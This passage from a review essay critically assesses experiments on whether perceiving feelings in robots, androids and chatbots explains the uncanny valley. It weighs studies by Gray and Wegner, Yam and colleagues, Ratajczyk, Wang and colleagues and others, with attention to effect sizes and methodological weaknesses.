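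The fall in intimacy for the machine-like counselor does not clearly support Gray and Wegner's theory either. The theory requires people to see feeling in the machine, but after high disclosure students rated the machine-like Cure lower on a scale of how natural, humanlike and conscious it seemed than after low disclosure (3.26 against 4.24). In a separate check, 41 adults did attribute more experience to Cure at each level of disclosure, but Jang and colleagues did not measure perceived experience after the main conversation. Students may have disbelieved a machine that described a past it could not have had. Another problem, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge, is that in the low-disclosure condition Cure talked about other people's feelings instead of making a weaker claim about its own.

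More seriously, Jang and colleagues did not measure eeriness. People can feel little intimacy with a machine without feeling uneasy, and the voice-assistant experiment suggests that a machine can become more attractive and eerier at once. The study was also not preregistered, and Jang and colleagues removed 21 people from the condition with a machine-like picture and low disclosure because an unusually large number of responses had arrived there within a short time, from people who differed from the rest of the sample before the chat began. That may have been a good reason, but the removal excluded about 40% of the people in the condition where intimacy was highest. The experiment suggests that appearance changes how people respond to a machine's talk about feelings, but it provides little evidence about the uncanny valley.

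### Reacting to an idea and reacting to a face

Vignettes let researchers describe a machine as having abilities that no machine is known to have, and assign those abilities at random, so any difference in unease must come from the description. Grundke and colleagues point out that there is often no other way to do this. They also argue that a written description can produce eeriness because eeriness is more than a visual impression. The evidence from vignettes suggests that many people find the idea of a feeling machine unsettling, and more so than the idea of a machine that plans.

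Readers of a vignette are told that a machine feels, whereas Gray and Wegner think people infer this from a humanlike face. Someone who reads that Ellix feels pain doesn't have to infer it, and has little else to react to. An android's skin or the way it moves might disturb people who never wonder whether it feels. Even Stein and MacDorman, who take the uncanny valley of mind seriously, write that people like or dislike a robot mainly because of its looks.

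Descriptions may matter less once people can see the machine. In *Head and Heart*, Grundke (2023) used videos of a person harming a robot in two experiments with 559 and 396 participants. Viewers' aversion came from the robot's apparent incompetence, not from the mental abilities the experiments gave it, although Grundke had predicted the latter. According to Jang and colleagues, a 2024 reanalysis by MacDorman found that describing a machine as able to feel had a negligible effect on eeriness when people could also see it.

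## Tests in which people see the robot

Vignettes cannot establish whether mind perception explains Mori's uncanny valley. Better evidence would come from experiments in which people see a robot and find it eerier because they think it can feel more. Researchers have looked for this effect by presenting the same robot as having different kinds of mind, by telling people beforehand that robots cannot feel, and by timing how quickly a face stops looking alive. Most results suggest that appearance matters more than perceived feeling.

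### Varying looks and mind together

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *More than appearance*, ran two experiments with 80 people each. The robots looked either mechanical or humanlike and had either low or high mental ability. Some robots directed this ability mainly at themselves, while others used it to read people's minds. Participants disliked the humanlike robots more than the mechanical ones. High mental ability made them dislike the humanlike robots more, but only if the ability was self-directed. High mental ability did not affect how they felt about the mechanical robots.

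Gray and Wegner's supercomputer had no face and still unnerved people, so on their account a mechanical robot with a rich mental life should have unnerved participants too. One possible reason it didn't is that "mental ability" covers much more than feeling. Yin and colleagues also measured likeability and treated it as the opposite of eeriness. But in *Now you feel it, now you don't*, Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016) found that the qualities that made a robot likeable were not the same as those that made it less eerie.

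Ratajczyk (2025), in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, measured eeriness directly in a virtual-reality experiment with 116 people. Participants sat in a virtual café and played twenty questions with a character that looked like either a robot or a realistic human. Half believed that an AI controlled the character, and half that another participant did. In fact, a hidden experimenter played recorded lines to everyone. The AI groups first read a mock newspaper article about how well such systems empathize, and the character made remarks such as "I'm glad I managed."

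Participants found the robot eerier than the human, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and appearance accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The character's supposed mind mattered less, as participants' belief about who controlled the character had no significant effect (p = 0.337) and accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

This differs from Stein and Ohler's result, in which people found characters eerier when they believed them to be autonomous AIs. With about 58 people in each group, Ratajczyk's experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5, so it could have missed a modest effect. Ratajczyk also did not ask participants how much feeling they saw in the character, and some participants may not have believed the article.

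Participants also found the robot eerier than the human-looking character, whoever they thought was controlling it, which is hard to explain on Gray and Wegner's account. If a human appearance suggests feeling, and feeling in a machine is unsettling, the AI that looked human should have been the eeriest character. Mori's curve allows for this result, because liking recovers as the likeness to a human becomes complete. The robot had a humanoid body, no facial expressions and a red light for a mouth, so it may have been near the bottom of the valley. In an earlier experiment by Ratajczyk, 94 people rated the same robot the eeriest of four characters, ahead of a more mechanical robot and two human figures. Mind perception does not easily explain the recovery, because a more convincing human figure should suggest more feeling and so be more disturbing to people who know that it is a machine.

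The earlier experiment gave the theory some indirect support. People who believed more strongly that human nature is unique found the eeriest robot eerier (a correlation of 0.30), but this belief was unrelated to their ratings of the other three characters. This result fits Gray and Wegner's theory if people who believe in human uniqueness are also surer that machines cannot feel, but it fits equally well with Stein and Ohler's idea that such robots threaten human distinctiveness.

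In *Robots with Display Screens* (2013), Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, including Wegner, had 30 people meet a healthcare robot that helped them take their blood pressure. Each person met the robot three times, with a humanlike face on its screen, a silver face, or no face. The silver face had the same shape as the humanlike one, but with metallic skin and blank holes for eyes. Participants attributed the most mind to the robot with the humanlike face and liked it best, while they found the silver face eerier. More perceived mind went with less eeriness here, but the blank eyes are an obvious alternative explanation for the unease.

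Broadbent and colleagues also criticized the 2012 comparison of Kaspar from the front and from behind, because the viewpoint may have affected people's impressions. In their own study, they showed all the faces from the front.

None of these experiments used enough robots to trace Mori's curve. Ratajczyk came closer by analyzing 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 real robots. Commenters used more eerie words, such as "creepy", for robots that looked more human overall, and the relationship was linear. A valley-shaped pattern appeared only when Ratajczyk ranked the robots by their facial features. That pattern fits Gray and Wegner's emphasis on expressive faces, but it also fits the explanation that the faces simply look wrong.

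### Changing what people believe about a robot they can see

If perceived feeling causes the unease, then changing how much feeling people see in a robot should change how eerie they find it, even if its looks stay the same. In *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) tried to reduce the feeling people see in robots. By "dehumanizing" a robot, they meant denying that it can feel. Gray also co-wrote the 2012 article.

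In the first test, 299 Americans watched the video of Kaspar's face. Their unease correlated with perceived experience (0.32) but not with perceived agency (0.01), as in the 2012 paper. People who tended to dehumanize others were less uneasy about Kaspar (a correlation of −0.20). The scale for this tendency included statements such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals," so high scorers may simply be harder to disturb. Based on the published correlations, perceived experience explains only about a fifth of the link between dehumanizing others and feeling less uneasy.

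The other two studies were experiments. In one, 782 Americans watched either Kaspar's humanlike face or a clip in which Kaspar looked mechanical. Half of them first read that robots cannot feel love, pain or pleasure and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits." In the other, 349 guests at a Japanese hotel staffed mostly by robots checked in with either a humanoid or a non-humanoid receptionist. A research assistant greeted all the guests and gave half of them a similar statement about robots.

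The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. The unease figures for the non-humanoid robots are estimates from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size.

| Robot | Statement that robots cannot feel | Experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar, humanlike | No | 2.39 | 2.90 |
| Kaspar, humanlike | Yes | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Kaspar, mechanical | No | 1.86 | 1.84 |
| Kaspar, mechanical | Yes | 1.46 | 1.75 |
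| Humanoid receptionist | No | 2.84 | 3.93 |
| Humanoid receptionist | Yes | 2.12 | 3.14 |
| Non-humanoid receptionist | No | 1.77 | 3.03 |
| Non-humanoid receptionist | Yes | 1.70 | 3.10 |

The statement reduced unease about the humanoid robot in both experiments (d of about 0.5 in each) and did not significantly change unease about the other robot. It also did not make hotel guests less satisfied with the receptionist. These results are the best evidence that beliefs about feeling affect reactions to a robot that people can see. The hotel experiment is especially valuable because guests dealt with real machines.

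However, unease did not closely follow perceived feeling. In the Kaspar experiment, people saw more experience in the humanlike version of the robot and felt more unease about it. The statement reduced the gap in perceived experience from 0.53 to 0.12 points, but only halved the gap in unease, from 1.06 to 0.52. In the hotel, the gap in unease disappeared, although guests still saw more feeling in the humanoid receptionist.

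The mediation results also suggest that something besides perceived experience affected unease. In the Kaspar experiment, unease was about 0.26 points higher for each extra point of perceived experience. The statement lowered perceived experience by 0.81 points, which would account for about 0.21 points, or a third, of the 0.63-point fall in unease. The same calculation for the hotel also gives about a third. Without the statement, perceived experience explained only about 13% of the effect of Kaspar's face, though it explained about 44% of the difference between the two receptionists.

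Yam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed what answers the researchers wanted. The statement was blunt, and in the hotel the same research assistants delivered it and handed out the survey. The statement may also have reassured people in other ways, since a collection of circuits that exists to help run a hotel does not sound threatening. In the Kaspar experiment, the comparison group read no text.

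MacDorman (2024) instead tried to increase perceived feeling. In an interview about the research, MacDorman said that leading people to ascribe more sentience to robots did not make them find the same robots eerier. This is hard to reconcile with Gray and Wegner's explanation. The participants did ascribe more sentience to the robots, so the result does not seem to be due to people dismissing the claim that a robot feels. MacDorman's result seems more informative about perceived feeling itself than the results of Yam and colleagues, which have several other explanations.

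MacDorman reanalyzed ten earlier experiments and found that describing a machine as able to feel hardly affected how eerie it seemed once people could see it. The reanalysis used meta-regression, which combines studies and tests which of their features go with larger or smaller effects. Jang and colleagues report that, in this reanalysis, a machine's looks often affected eeriness more than the description did. Ten experiments are few for this method, and those that showed a machine may have differed from the others in further ways. But the pattern would explain why Gray and Wegner found a large effect with a questionnaire about a computer and only a small one with a video of Kaspar.

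According to Jang and colleagues, MacDorman thinks mind perception remains important for AI without a body and will probably matter more as AI advances. A chatbot has no skin or eyes that could look wrong, so people have little to react to except what it says and the mind they perceive in it.

### Granting a mind and then withdrawing it

In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020) tested the dehumanization hypothesis, which reverses Gray and Wegner's account. According to this hypothesis, people detect a face within about a tenth of a second and immediately attribute a mind to it, because they readily see human qualities in things. After about 400 milliseconds, they begin to distinguish living faces from lifeless ones. If they are looking at an android's face, they then stop attributing a mind to it, which makes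 the android seem eerie.

Wang and colleagues argued that the two theories make opposite predictions about what happens the longer people look at an android. It should look less alive if they start by seeing it as human, but more alive if they start by seeing it as a machine and then infer a mind. To test this, they showed 58 students 57 faces of humans, androids and mechanical-looking robots, and asked how alive each one looked on a scale from 1 to 6.

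| Face | 100 ms | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.07 | 4.90 | 4.93 |
| Android | 3.14 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Mechanical robot | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Only the ratings of the androids fell significantly, and nearly all of the fall came between 100 and 500 milliseconds, as the dehumanization hypothesis predicts.

The result is weaker evidence against Gray and Wegner's explanation than it seems. They never said how long it takes to infer a mind from a face, and people might do so within the first 100 milliseconds. Even after a second, participants rated androids much more alive than mechanical robots, which is consistent with the claim that a humanlike face suggests a mind. A robot can also look alive without seeming able to feel pain or fear.

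The order of the trials is also a problem. Every student saw all the faces for 100 milliseconds, then for 500, and then for 1,000. They may have rated the androids lower in the later rounds because they had learned which faces were artificial.

A follow-up experiment makes this more likely. Wang and colleagues had two groups of 22 students rate the faces both unaltered and with a filter that removed either the coarse or the fine detail after the first 100 milliseconds. With the filter, the androids no longer looked less alive over time, and they seemed less uncanny (3.99 instead of 4.39 out of 6 in one group, and 3.83 instead of 4.07 in the other). Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the loss of apparent life causes the eeriness.

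But the 100-millisecond images were unfiltered in both versions, so their ratings should have matched. Students rated the androids 3.46 in the normal version and 2.69 in the filtered one, and the other group showed a similar difference. The fall disappeared mainly because the ratings started lower in the filtered version. This was probably because students had already seen the faces in the normal version. Familiarity could also have made the androids less uncanny, and Wang and colleagues mention repeated exposure as a limitation.

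The dehumanization hypothesis could also explain the results of Yam and colleagues. People who heard in advance that robots cannot feel may never have seen a mind in the robot, so they had no such impression to lose. Their lower unease therefore fits both theories. MacDorman's result is harder to interpret, because under the dehumanization hypothesis unease comes from losing an impression of mind, not from how much sentience people ascribe to the robot in the end.

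### When the unease appears in childhood

Brink and colleagues, who again include Gray, wanted to know whether the unease is innate or learned. An inborn aversion to faulty or diseased-looking faces should be present in very young children, whereas unease that depends on believing that machines have no minds should appear only once children have formed that belief.

Their results favor the view that the unease is learned, since it appeared only from about age nine. The standardized effect of seeing Kaspar's face grew from 0.18 at nine to 0.55 at sixteen. The youngest children could use the rating scale, since they rated the friendlier robot Nao as less creepy than either view of Kaspar. In a separate check, nearly all the three-year-olds in one group picked the strange toy when asked which was creepy.

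Brink and colleagues suggest that young children are comfortable with robots that have minds because they expect robots to have them. They cite earlier research in which five-year-olds were less likely than three-year-olds to believe that a robot dog could think or feel happy. But their own study did not test whether each child's expectations about machines predicted that child's unease, and children also learn a great deal about faces before they are nine.

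The evidence on perceived mind is weaker. The link between perceived mind and creepiness was negative in the youngest children. By age sixteen it was positive (0.23), as Gray and Wegner would predict, but far from statistically significant (p = 0.42).

Broadbent and colleagues also mention research in which infants showed an uncanny valley effect from 12 months, after they had gained experience of real faces. Infants presumably have no beliefs about what machines can feel. If both findings are right, some of the reaction to odd faces begins long before children have any beliefs about robots, and the unease that Brink and colleagues measured may develop later and add to it.

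### People who seem to lack a mind

The "human zombie" half of the 2012 article has received much less attention. Quadflieg and colleagues examined both halves together, using pictures of social situations instead of written descriptions. In an online study, 155 people rated forty pictures of a robot with a person, in scenes such as giving directions, hugging or donating money to a beggar. In a laboratory study, 106 people rated twenty such pictures and twenty matching ones with a human in place of the robot.

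Quadflieg and colleagues found that people seemed eerier the less capable of emotion they appeared. This supports Gray and Wegner's prediction in milder, more ordinary cases than a man who cannot feel pain or fear. But people also seemed eerier the less intelligent and considerate they appeared, whereas in Gray and Wegner's 2012 study the man who could not plan was hardly more unsettling than the normal man. Observers may be uneasy about people whose minds seem unusual, whether or not they seem to lack feeling.

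The results for robots contradict the other half of the theory. In the online study, robots seemed slightly eerier the less capable of emotion they appeared, though this link disappeared when the analysis included how animate and humanlike they looked. In the laboratory study, eeriness had no link with apparent emotion. The best predictor of eeriness was how useless the robot seemed.

Quadflieg and colleagues also asked how believable each robot was, which gives a rough measure of violated expectations. In the online study, robots that seemed more capable of emotion were less believable but not eerier. This suggests that a robot can contradict what people expect of machines without disturbing them, which counts against the idea that violated expectations cause the unease. The evidence is only tentative, because the laboratory study did not reproduce the link between perceived emotion and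 believability.

These studies were correlational. The still pictures also all showed the same type of robot, so the studies provide little evidence about androids that are almost human. Gray and Wegner could also reply that participants were playing along with the scenes. Participants in the online study attributed a fair amount of emotion to the robots, far more than people usually attribute to machines in surveys. Someone who sees a robot hugging a person may call it emotional without believing that it feels anything.
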